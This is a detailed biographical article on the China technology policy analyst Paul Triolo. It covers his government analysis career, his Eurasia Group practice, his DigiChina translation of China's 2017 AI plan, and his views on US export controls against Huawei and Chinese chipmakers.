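# Paul Triolo: career of a China technology policy analyst, from US government to Eurasia Group and DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group

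## Engineer and government analyst: the career before Eurasia Group

Paul Triolo is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. According to DGA Group's biography, *Paul Triolo*, he is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group (ASG), which helps companies deal with governments and regulators, and leads its technology policy work from Washington. He started as an engineer in Silicon Valley, then spent more than 25 years analysing China for the US government. He then moved to the consultancy Eurasia Group, where he founded the Geo-Technology practice, which advised clients on politics and technology. He also argues in public about US limits on technology sales to China. Kaiser Kuo (2025), introducing him in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, an episode of the podcast Sinica, said that Triolo had "made no secret" of how he felt about the limits that the first Trump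 administration and the Biden administration imposed.

Triolo's years before Eurasia Group are the hardest part of his career to document. Nearly all public information about them comes from short biographies on the websites of his employers and of institutions that hosted him. People usually supply such biographies themselves, and several of these share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

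### From electrical engineering to China

Triolo took his first degree, in electrical engineering, at Pennsylvania State University. The type of degree is uncertain. DGA Group lists a B.A., as does *Paul Triolo*, a page from DigiChina, the Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents. The Paulson Institute, a think tank where he has been a senior adviser, lists a Bachelor of Science. American universities more often award a B.S. in engineering, which supports the Paulson version, but only a university record would settle the question.

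He then worked as an engineer for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. Neither DGA Group nor DigiChina names the firm or gives the dates. Testing comes near the end of chipmaking, and most of that business later went to Asia. In *U.S. policy on China tech and chips*, a 2022 podcast transcript from The China Project, Triolo said Taiwan had well over half of the world's capacity for assembling, packaging and testing chips.

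In 1987, Triolo was working in the chip industry, translating from Russian, and had just begun to study international relations. He turned to the rise of China after reading a New York Times story about it, according to *Paul Triolo* (2022), a profile by the German news publisher Table.Media. The anecdote presumably came from Triolo. He went on to receive an M.A. in international relations from the Catholic University. DGA Group gives no year for the degree, but it is probably the course he had just started in 1987.

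The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Triolo in 2022 when he joined it as a non-resident senior associate. Asked in the interview, published as *Paul Triolo*, how someone with a technical background ended up in policy, he said Silicon Valley had got him "a ticket to government work". He explained that a lot of government policy touches technology, and that training in electrical engineering gave him "a perspective that policymakers wanted to hear". He could start from how the chip industry works and then trace what a policy would do to it. He said people who can do both are hard to find, and that early in his career he "happened to be able to fill that role".

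Triolo gave this explanation of his own success some decades later, and no former superior has given a public account to compare with it. The same interview contains a small example of the method. CSIS asked which technology sector US policymakers should watch most closely, and Triolo named electric vehicles and batteries, semiconductors, 5G mobile networks and advanced manufacturing. He wanted Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, the bill to subsidise chipmaking in the United States. He also wanted the government to set up an office to administer the money and work with allies so that the countries did not bid against each other with subsidies.

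He then turned to components. A Tesla contains dozens of magnets. Pumps use about 10% of the world's electricity, he said, and the main way to make them more efficient is to fit better motors, which need rare-earth magnets. A country that cares about cars or energy therefore has to care where it gets rare earths, so he wanted lasting incentives for that sector too. An economist might have made the same recommendation, but probably without reasoning from individual components.

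### More than 25 years in government

The fullest account of his government service is a biography on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, last updated in July 2018. According to ChinaFile, Triolo held senior positions for more than 25 years and worked mainly on China's rise as a science, technology and cyber power. He provided analytic support to the president and senior policymakers. He was the lead drafter of several national estimates on cyberspace and on China's technology innovation and industrial policies; these estimates are the most formal judgments that US intelligence agencies produce. He also worked extensively on internet governance, the rules and institutions through which countries, companies and technical bodies jointly run the internet.

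ChinaFile gives no start or end date for Triolo's government service. He was still in the chip industry in 1987, and by July 2018 he had left government after more than 25 years. He must therefore have joined between 1987 and 1993 and left no earlier than 2012.

The agency Triolo worked for is not public. DGA Group and ChinaFile mention only the US government. Kuo came closest to naming it on a 2022 podcast, transcribed by The China Project, when he said Triolo had been a research analyst at "a certain three letter agency". The remark fits intelligence work, but several US intelligence agencies go by three letters. A declassified CIA paper on the estimating system explains that the drafters of estimates come from many agencies, so Triolo's role as a drafter does not identify his employer either.

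ChinaFile and SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, have both published the claim about national estimates. Their wording is almost identical, down to a joke about Triolo being his family's chief technology officer, so the two pages plainly reproduce one text and count as one source. That text describes the estimates as "widely acclaimed" but gives no title or year for any of them. Agencies normally keep estimates classified, so an outsider cannot check the acclaim. The shorter biographies at the Paulson Institute and DGA Group omit the estimates, perhaps only for brevity.

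No official document has surfaced that names Triolo as a drafter. The government has declassified some estimates on China, and *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article on how little outsiders can learn about the country, cites a study of them when discussing the early 1960s, long before he could have written one. The claim rests on his own biography, though nothing contradicts it, and a false claim would be risky for someone whose clients and readers include many former officials.

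### How a national estimate comes about

The lead drafter's role is easier to establish because the procedure is public. National Intelligence Estimates come from the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the steps as they stood during the later part of Triolo's service.

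Senior civilian or military officials, or leaders in Congress, usually ask for an estimate, though the council can start one itself. The national intelligence officer for the subject then writes the terms of reference, a short paper that defines the questions, divides up the drafting and sets a schedule. The officer sends it to the agencies for comment and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, selects a lead drafter.

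Analysts from several agencies may contribute to the first draft. The council criticises it before the wider intelligence community sees it. Representatives of the agencies then meet to go through the draft line by line and attach a level of confidence to each main judgment. They also talk to the people who collected the intelligence, to check that the draft does not rest on bad sources. The heads of the agencies (16 at the time) then review and approve the estimate as a board, and the council distributes it to the president's senior officials and to Congress.

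All this normally takes several months and can take more than a year. For an estimate on terrorist threats to the United States, the council began holding roundtables on the terms of reference in October 2006, and a draft went to the agencies the following May, before several days of coordination meetings, according to a statement reproduced by OODA Loop, a security news site. The notorious exception is the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which the agencies finished in less than a month and which was wrong in important parts.

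None of these accounts describes the lead drafter's job, but the steps imply that the drafter has to turn the terms of reference into an argument, fit other people's contributions into it, and then defend or amend the wording when agencies object. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 report for members of Congress, notes that an agency that disagrees can put its alternative view in the text or a footnote. The conclusions are issued as the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, not the drafter's, so even a declassified estimate might be of little help in connecting a judgment to Triolo.

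The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, who found that the drafters of estimates were usually the same analysts whose earlier work supplied the material. If that held for China, Triolo was probably one of the government's main analysts of Chinese technology before anyone asked him to lead an estimate. The review also found that preparing an estimate consisted mostly of compiling earlier judgments and arguing over disagreements, and that with few exceptions estimates had "not carried great weight in policy deliberations". John McLaughlin, a deputy director of central intelligence who had run the process, told investigators of the September 11 attacks that negotiation watered the judgments down.

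The role is therefore decent evidence that colleagues trusted his knowledge, but poor evidence that he changed policy. Secret information may also have added more to some of his subjects than to others. The Congressional Research Service considers estimates most valuable when they draw on sensitive collection or on trends that outsiders cannot see, and says leading academics may do just as well on subjects such as China's long-term evolution. By that standard, an estimate on Chinese cyber operations would have been more valuable than one on industrial policy, much of which Beijing announces in public documents.

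An estimate also covers only developments abroad. It does not directly compare American and foreign capabilities, and by tradition it leaves out detailed US plans. An analyst could write at length about how China was building a chip industry without being asked whether the United States should try to stop it. Triolo's later public writing is largely about that question.

### Export controls and the two kinds of firm

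Export controls forbid selling certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. For example, the United States bars Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried some firms had obtained the chips anyway through subsidiaries outside China.

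While that kind of control applies to a product, the US Commerce Department's Entity List applies to buyers: foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the list in May 2019, and American suppliers then needed permission to sell it their chips.

Huawei could still turn to chipmakers in other countries. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. In August 2020 the US government widened its action against Huawei to cover chips from foreign suppliers that used US technology, a step that "set off alarm bells in Beijing", as Triolo told The China Project. The rule reaches far because, as he pointed out in the same conversation, American companies dominate the software for designing chips and much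 of the machinery for making them. A factory in Taiwan may depend on American tools at almost every stage even if it never ships anything through the United States.

Companies and investors pay for advice on such rules, and the two firms Triolo joined after government sell different kinds of it. A political-risk consultancy such as Eurasia Group sells forecasts and analysis of political events. A pension fund that owns shares in a chip company, for instance, wants to know how likely a new export control is and how it would affect the share price, but does not need to influence the government's decision. A strategic advisory firm such as ASG helps companies that have to deal with the government directly to understand a regulator, decide what to ask for and make their case.

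His clients roughly follow that division. At Eurasia Group he often worked with pension funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), according to *Paul Triolo*, a biography by the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington policy institute. At ASG he advises technology and financial companies on political and regulatory matters. But at both firms, the biography adds, he helped AI companies follow regulation around the world and organise themselves to deal with regulators in the European Union, the United States and China.

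## Eurasia Group: founding and leading the Geo-Technology practice

Triolo probably joined Eurasia Group in 2016. His public biographies give no date, but according to The Wire China, an online business magazine, he has written regularly about technology policy since that year. Intelligence analysts seldom publish policy commentary under their own names, so he had most likely left government by then. He was certainly at the firm in 2017, because he is listed there in the byline of Creemers, Triolo and Webster's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a brief on the strategy Beijing published that July. If he went straight from government to Eurasia Group, his 25 years in government began no later than 1991 or 1992.

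It is less certain when the practice began. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists Erik Fish as a director of geo-technology at Eurasia Group since February 2016. Such directories often give the date someone joined a company rather than the date they started the listed job, so the entry is weak evidence that the team already existed. In July 2018, ChinaFile still called the practice the firm's newest.

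### Subjects, clients and staff

In 2018, ChinaFile's list of the practice's subjects included cybersecurity, internet governance, telecoms regulation, AI, automation, financial technology and "ambient intelligence" (electronics built into people's surroundings). A later biography from the Paulson Institute omits ambient intelligence and adds 5G and green technology. Neither list includes semiconductors, the subject of the practice's most detailed public report.

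The Korea Economic Institute calls Triolo the practice's founder, head and managing director. The practice advised paying funds and AI companies mostly in private, so outsiders can judge only the reports the firm released for free. Those reports presumably also served as advertising. The one on semiconductors lists phone numbers and email addresses for Triolo and Kevin Allison ahead of its findings.

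Allison was a director in the practice and the colleague most often named alongside Triolo. According to SEMI's *Kevin Allison*, he had covered Silicon Valley for the Financial Times, written a column at Reuters and sold shares at UBS. His degrees were in biochemistry and public policy. He was also a senior editor of Signal, the firm's newsletter on geopolitics, where he explained the practice's subjects to general readers. His *We need to talk about the geopolitics of 5G*, for example, introduced the contest over mobile networks just before Presidents Trump and Xi met at a Group of 20 summit in 2018. Eurasia Group published a special report on 5G at about the same time.

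Fish's speciality was advice to multinational companies, and his earlier jobs were in sales and business development. How large the team became is unclear.

### The 2017 forecast on Chinese AI

In December 2017 the firm published *AI in China*, a white paper that Triolo wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China and founder of the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. They aimed to show where China trailed the United States in AI and where it was moving ahead.

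Lee and Triolo's main argument was that China had more data for AI systems to learn from. They thought that a very good scientist with a great deal of data would beat a brilliant one with little. China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, ordered ten times as many meals online and made 50 times as many mobile payments, according to a summary by GZERO Media (2017), Eurasia Group's media company. Axios' *New paper* (2017) adds a figure of 300 times for shared bicycles. China has about four times the population of the United States, which is enough to explain the figure for phone users but not the others. Lee and Triolo called the data advantage "insurmountable". They also expected Chinese companies to gain from lighter bureaucracy and weaker union resistance to things like driverless trucks.

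Several forecasts followed. Beijing would become a co-leader with Silicon Valley in AI innovation. Chinese self-driving technology was two years behind but would later at least share the lead. Among the large internet companies, Alibaba would hold its own against Amazon, Tencent would lead Facebook, and Baidu would keep trailing Google. Axios' summary gives no deadlines for these forecasts, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

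The broad forecast has held up well. In *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft comparison with US policy, yjernite calls the two countries the most influential centres of AI development. A study by MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face found that Chinese open-source language models had 17.1% of global downloads over the preceding year, against 15.8% for American ones, according to Cheng's *AI milk tea a taste of new smart economy* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Downloads measure the popularity of freely available models, though, not which country has the best ones. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, finds that China is strongest at applying AI, including in robotics and autonomous driving.

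The reasoning has done worse, because computing power turned out to be the scarce input. The same Singapore brief lists advanced chips and chipmaking tools among China's main constraints, but chips are absent from Axios' list of the white paper's main points. By 2026 Triolo himself was writing about the shortage. After a visit to Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) described in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* how Chinese developers were working around it. Lee's view had changed too. In a talk covered in VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he predicted that China would dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing, but that the United States would keep a substantial lead in research and business AI.

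### Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025 was Beijing's plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing and become self-sufficient in important high-tech industries. The Trump administration said the plan's state support gave Chinese companies an unfair advantage and endangered US security. By June 2018, the Treasury was preparing limits on Chinese investment in American technology. Triolo argued against that approach twice in one week.

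On 28 June the podcast China in the World released a conversation between Triolo and Paul Haenle of Carnegie China about China's Made in China 2025 plan. As ChinaFile's *Made in China 2025* summarises it, he acknowledged concerns that the plan broke World Trade Organization rules, encouraged companies to acquire Western technology unfairly, and might create excess capacity in China and distort markets abroad. But he advised Washington not to restrict Chinese investment in fields such as AI, where Americans and Chinese worked together extensively, and not to overreact to a plan that might not succeed.

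Two days earlier, in ChinaFile's *Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech?*, a written exchange among China specialists, he had described the US-China technology relationship as "competitive entanglement". Microsoft and Google drew on Chinese software engineers, American investors funded Chinese AI start-ups, and American companies dominated the Chinese market for the graphics processors that run AI in data centres. China imported more than $200 billion of chips a year, and that revenue paid for innovation at Western companies. He saw little threat in the chip factories China was building, most of which were one or two generations behind the best.

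Rush Doshi, another contributor, wanted firmer measures. He thought that spending more on American research would achieve little if China could obtain the results through cyber-espionage, forced technology sharing and state-backed takeovers. He proposed "managed interdependence", in which Washington would regularly consult companies and universities, perhaps set up an office to coordinate policy on technology transfer, and look harder at sensitive sectors. Triolo said he could accept a version of this, but his version mostly involved bringing international practice on cybersecurity reviews and data flows to China and having several countries press it to open its markets. They disagreed about how much of China's progress came from theft and coercion rather than ordinary business, and neither gave a figure.

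### Huawei on the Entity List, May 2019

On 15 May 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that let the government block purchases of foreign telecoms equipment on security grounds. The Commerce Department announced the same day that it would put Huawei on the Entity List. The listing covered Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Triolo saw the move partly as diplomacy aimed at European governments, which were then deciding whether to let Huawei build their 5G networks. In KPBS's *U.S. Move To Isolate Huawei Sends Ripples Through Global Supply Chain* (2019), a report from the broadcaster NPR, he called the listing "a direct message to Europe" and said Washington could let some companies keep selling to Huawei "while ultimately holding the cards". In a note quoted by the South African news site TechCentral, he and his colleagues Michael Hirson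 and Jeffrey Wright called the action "a grave escalation" and warned that networks around the world would be at risk if Huawei could not update software or replace hardware. On CNBC two days after the announcement, Triolo said that such measures complicated US-China trade talks.

The administration justified the listing on national security grounds. Officials suspected Huawei of helping Beijing to spy, and the Justice Department accused it of deliberately violating sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied both. Some of the listing's supporters in Congress hoped it would destroy the company. Senator Tom Cotton, who had co-sponsored a bill to ban exports to Huawei outright, wrote "Huawei 5G, RIP" in a post reproduced by the blog Vanishing Mediator (2019).

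Eurasia Group did not expect the full ban to take effect. It predicted that the administration would issue licences to all of Huawei's American suppliers and keep the option of withdrawing them. This prediction was about half right. On 20 May the Commerce Department issued a temporary general licence that let certain dealings with Huawei continue, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff records. But the stated policy for ordinary applications was a "presumption of denial", according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. In practice suppliers found many ways around the listing, as Triolo's team later acknowledged, and Huawei kept getting its best chips from Taiwan for another year.

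### The 2020 rule

On 8 May 2020 Triolo spoke at an online session of the National Committee on US-China Relations with Anja Manuel, a consultant and one of the committee's directors. The topics listed in the committee's *China's Tech Rise* included the policies behind China's rise and how American companies should respond to it.

A week later the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei and its design subsidiary, HiSilicon. The main target was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made HiSilicon's most advanced chips. The department accused Huawei of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the Entity List, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). The trade publication Converge Digest quoted Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross as saying that this was "not how a responsible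 global corporate citizen behaves" and that the rules had to change to keep US technology from enabling "malign activities".

Huawei could still buy finished chips from other designers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. In August the department closed off this option by extending the rule to almost any component made with US technology if Huawei was involved in the transaction. It also listed 38 more affiliates and withdrew the temporary licence, according to *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions; Aims to Close Loopholes* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Triolo told Fortune in September 2020 that Huawei's supply chain had gone from "restricted" to "almost totally shut off".

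### The semiconductor report

That month Triolo and Allison's practice published Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors* (2020), on what the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few places meant for politics and for companies. It relied on the judgment of the firm's analysts and specialists in various countries, supported by industry data. The data included counts of the companies working at each "process node", a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. At the end of 2019 there were 94 companies at 180 nanometres, 19 of them Chinese, but only three at 5 nanometres: TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and Intel.

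China had earmarked more than $200 billion to catch up, but Triolo's team thought Chinese manufacturers were unlikely to join the top tier within the next decade, and put SMIC, the best of them, three to five years behind the leaders. The team attributed this mainly to the high and rising cost of research and the difficulty of installing and running equipment for mass production below 10 nanometres. One bottleneck was extreme ultraviolet lithography. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and finer circuits need shorter wavelengths. Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometre light, produced by firing lasers at microscopic droplets of tin in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML sold these machines, for more than $140 million each, and Washington was pressing the Netherlands to keep SMIC from getting one.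 Without them, China might have no workable way to make chips below 7 to 10 nanometres.

The decade runs until 2030, so the main forecast can't be fully judged yet, but it looks sound so far. SMIC did reach 7 nanometres with older equipment, and in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that used the resulting chip. SMIC was already claiming it could do this when the team wrote the report, and they said that success would be a major breakthrough but would still leave the company behind. They also expected Chinese companies to build systems from weaker chips that were "good enough" for some uses, much as Triolo and his co-authors found AI developers doing in 2026.

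The report's warning about Huawei was too gloomy, or at least too early. The team wrote that the new restrictions could cripple the company and might leave it unable to compete globally in the long run. Many others agreed at the time, including the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which judged in an article on the August rule that Huawei was "quickly running out of options". The report was right that the government was moving towards subsidies, but wrong about how soon they would come. It said that federal money for American chip factories was a matter of how much and when, and that a first package could pass by the end of September 2020. Triolo was still urging Congress to pass the CHIPS Act in 2022.

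The report's conclusions on whether export controls work were mixed. Restrictions would spur China to build a separate industry and push Chinese companies to design American parts out of their products. But if Washington also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, China would take longer to become self-sufficient. A government that mainly wanted to gain time could have read that as an argument for tighter controls.

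Triolo had earlier described the US and Chinese technology industries simply as entangled, but by 2020 he saw telecommunications moving toward a near-complete split. He wrote *The Telecommunications Industry in US–China Context: Evolving toward Near-Complete Bifurcation* (Triolo 2020) for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, as part of a series on whether more technological separation was feasible and desirable. He expected a less complete break in chips, since neither side had the money, people and technology to build a wholly separate system easily.

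## DigiChina, the University of Pennsylvania and other research affiliations

While advising investors at Eurasia Group, Triolo also helped produce free translations of Chinese policy documents through DigiChina. The project published its first work in July 2017 from New America, a Washington think tank. According to New America, it "emerged organically" from a group of scholars and analysts who followed Chinese technology. By the time an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT gave it $250,000, DigiChina had published work by 12 people from 10 organisations.

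Ian Wallace, who directed New America's cybersecurity programme, thought DigiChina needed a university partner to reach its potential. New America (2019) announced in June that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center. Stanford now houses the project, and the Ford Foundation is its main funder, according to DigiChina.

### Translating the 2017 AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later, Triolo and three colleagues published what New America calls the first complete English translation. The colleagues were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, who became DigiChina's editor, and Elsa Kania, who wrote on the Chinese military's interest in AI. The four took joint responsibility for any errors, and there is no public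 record of who translated which part.

The plan sets targets for three dates, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in renminbi (RMB), the Chinese currency:

| Year | Level to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
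| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The figures for the core industry imply growth of about 20% a year throughout the 2020s. Most foreign coverage reported the 2030 goal. The drafters also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top specialists.

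Triolo and Webster wrote the politics section of the brief that accompanied the translation. They thought the plan came largely from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to nearly every other science programme to stay relevant. They doubted that officials would really lead, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected these companies' existing momentum to put China among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, with or without a plan.

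They also questioned what it would mean for one country to "lead" in AI, since many applications depend on data from a particular language, culture or place. A Chinese company might build the best language software for Chinese users and still be unable to sell it in other languages, and a driverless car needs detailed maps of the roads it uses. Triolo and Webster did praise the plan's attention to law and ethics as unusually foresighted, and urged the United States and the European Union to develop approaches that reflected their own values.

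Their point about companies has held up. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which released the Chinese models that most alarmed Washington in 2025 and 2026, are private start-ups founded years after the plan. The language example has not held up. Large language models work in many languages, and in July 2026 the analyst Kendra Schaefer wrote in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* of the "global popularity" of Chinese open-source tools.

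### Wei Dai's complaint

On 10 August 2017 a user posted the brief on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, replied that the translation contained errors and awkward wording. The main error concerned *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean "safety" or "security". Dai wrote that the translators had always used "security" in the part of the plan about supervising AI, instead of judging from context.

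Dai was right about that part. Its heading is "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system", and the text below mentions "AI security monitoring" and "AI security certification" and calls for keeping AI "secure and controllable". The word "safety" never appears there. Elsewhere in the document, the translators did vary their choice, writing of "potential safety risks" and of "safety management" laws for driverless cars and service robots. The fault was limited to that part, perhaps because four people had divided up a long text and worked fast.

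It still affects the meaning. The passage covers national security and state secrets, but it also calls for tests of how risky, uncertain and interpretable AI systems are. Someone reading only the English could mistake all of it for a plan to protect the state and its networks, and conclude that Beijing had little interest in AI accidents. Dai's own version uses "safety" in the heading but keeps "national security" where the context requires it.

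The plan also says China will study "robot alienation", a phrase no one could explain with certainty. When a reader asked about it, Dai said the Chinese term usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, and guessed that the drafters meant robots developing values alien to ours. The reader passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

In October 2018, Webster changed the plan's name in DigiChina's translation from "Next Generation" to "New Generation", but he did not change the rest of the text, including the passage. In a 2025 editor's note, he acknowledged the difficulty with *anquan*, writing that the English translation is "rarely perfect" and depends on context.

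### The 2018 paper with Jimmy Goodrich

Seven months after the plan came out, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) looked at what the government had done about it. Goodrich was vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, so he had a professional interest in how Washington saw Chinese chips.

Triolo and Goodrich found that fifteen agencies had joined an office led by the science ministry to carry out the plan, and the Chinese military had three separate organisations in it. The ministry had also named four companies to an AI "National Team": Alibaba for smart cities, Baidu for driverless vehicles, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice recognition. All four were already doing the work, and officials seemed "keen to take credit". Triolo and Goodrich thought the government was taking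 advantage of a boom that private companies had started. They recalled that earlier national campaigns for big data and the "internet of things" had faded.

They expected the state to make a difference as a customer. City governments would buy systems for traffic and public services, and companies such as Alibaba could count on that demand.

China's weak points were basic research and chips. It had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, while the United States had many dozens. The only Chinese maker of graphics processors funded by the national chip fund was developing military products at least ten years behind the best. Chinese firms were also about a decade behind in reprogrammable chips. Beijing was putting more than $40 billion into memory chips and chip factories, but was making no comparable effort to develop the processors AI needed. None of the world's ten biggest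 spenders on chip research was Chinese.

Triolo and Goodrich called the foreign lead in established AI chips "insurmountable". Two months earlier, Triolo and Kai-Fu Lee had used the same word for China's advantage in data. The two claims are compatible, but each paper read alone gives a very different impression of who was ahead. The chip paper, which Lee commented on in draft, has proved the better guide because computing power became the scarce input. China's research gap has closed faster. Xiaomeng Lu, a director in Triolo's old practice at Eurasia Group, wrote in the 2026 DigiChina forum that Chinese models were "approaching the frontier".

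### Other work for DigiChina

Triolo's other early pieces dealt mostly with internet policy. In September 2017 he helped translate *Deepening the Implementation of General Secretary Xi Jinping's Strategic Thinking* (2017), a Communist Party journal article by the Cyberspace Administration of China on making the country a "cyber superpower". He and Webster recommended it in their introduction as a guide to the leadership's aims. Around the end of that year, Triolo, Sacks and colleagues wrote *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, which reviewed how officials were applying the law, including its first enforcement actions on data protection and the unfinished rules for foreign companies.

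Webster cited at least one of Triolo's DigiChina pieces in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The 2018 article, which Triolo wrote with others, covered Xi's push for home-grown "core technologies". Because Webster edited DigiChina, the citation is weak evidence of wider influence.

### Xi's message to the Politburo, 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that the only previous session on AI was in October 2018.

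On 5 May, DigiChina published comments from eight specialists in *Forum: Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Triolo's were among the most combative. He thought the timing of Xi's message was important because it came a few months after DeepSeek had impressed the industry. He also thought it mattered that China's leaders increasingly believed the United States was racing to gain a decisive advantage over them by building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He wrote that Xi's call for chips and software free of foreign dependence was a direct response to what the leadership "likely sees as an existential threat" from falling behind. He also blamed US policy, especially a planned framework to control where in the world companies could develop and use advanced AI, which the Trump administration dropped later in May. He concluded that for Xi and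 the Politburo, it was "game on for AI supremacy".

Others read the same official report more calmly. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier party statements, and pointed out that the report did not mention AGI or even large language models. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing expected to win by spreading AI through the economy instead of racing for AGI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment agreed with Triolo that China wanted self-sufficiency, but was more interested in Xi's warning of "unprecedented" risks. Triolo did not discuss the report's paragraph on safety, but Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that a whole paragraph on the subject is unusual for such a document.

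Triolo's claim about chips was well supported, because Xi had named them. The claim about supremacy is weaker, because Triolo inferred the leaders' fears from the timing and Xi's wording, and one might have expected leaders preparing for a race to AGI to mention it.

### The University of Pennsylvania

Triolo's connection with the University of Pennsylvania is slight. Its Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations, which began in January 2020, lists him in *Contributors* alongside Toner, Webster and others. The entry gives his title at Albright Stonebridge Group, so it dates from 2022 or later.

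The *Project Statement* of the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations distinguishes Contributors from Project Fellows and Senior Advisors. Project Fellows are younger China specialists, chosen by competition, who write policy papers. Senior Advisors give continuing advice. Contributors provide "valuable participation", which the project does not define further. There is no public sign that Triolo has held a degree, a faculty post or a fellowship at Penn. His engineering degree is from Penn State, a different university.

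He also gave an online talk in 2020 for Penn's Center for the Study of Contemporary China (CSCC), which then hosted the project. An unsigned CSCC blog post, *How Far Will US-China Technology Decoupling Go in the Post-Pandemic Era?*, summarised the talk. "Decoupling" means separating the two countries' supply chains and technology industries.

The summary doesn't clearly separate the blogger's opinions from Triolo's. Triolo said that Americans worried too much about China's merging of civilian and military technology, and about its more aspirational plans. The same sentence of the summary adds that "the fact remains that the US should decouple", which is almost certainly the blogger's own view, since Triolo went on to recommend a middle path. He wanted the United States to rearrange its supply lines in Asia to balance security against efficiency, and the White House to return to orderly decisions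 that considered long-term economic costs. He described the situation as a "tech cold war", and saw hostility to China in both American parties as the biggest obstacle to normal relations. Congress then had 319 bills that concerned China, many of them meant to punish it.

The summary also includes a warning that American chipmakers would "lose a fortune" if the countries separated, and that Chinese industry would be crippled. The blogger does not attribute this to Triolo, but it resembles what Triolo wrote in 2018 about chip revenue paying for Western innovation.

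### Think-tank titles and Track 2 dialogues

Triolo has held several other titles, most of them while working full-time as a consultant. The dates below are only those supported by evidence and may not cover his full terms.

| Organisation | Title | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America | China Digital Economy Fellow (non-resident) | 2018 to 2020 | Apparently over |
| Paulson Institute | Senior Advisor on Technology | From his Eurasia Group years | Unclear |
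| CSIS | Senior Associate (non-resident) | 2022 to 2024 | Former |
| Asia Society Policy Institute | Honorary Senior Fellow | From 2025 at the latest | Apparently current |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Life member | In his employer's current biography | Current |
| Partnership on AI | Informal adviser | Before or during 2024 | Former |

Triolo's Paulson Institute post is the hardest of his affiliations to confirm as current. DGA Group still lists it as current, and a 2026 US Chamber of Commerce speaker biography repeats DGA Group's text, but a biography in the Cairo Review, a policy journal, describes it as a past position. The Paulson Institute described the job as working with MacroPolo, its in-house think tank, on Chinese AI and semiconductors. MacroPolo has since closed after eight years, so that work has ended even if he keeps the title.

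A biography that SEMI used for a 2024 event listed Triolo as a senior associate at CSIS, but CSIS now labels him "former". By 2024, his role at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with researchers and campaigners, was also described in the past tense. Neither the start date nor the end date of that role is public.

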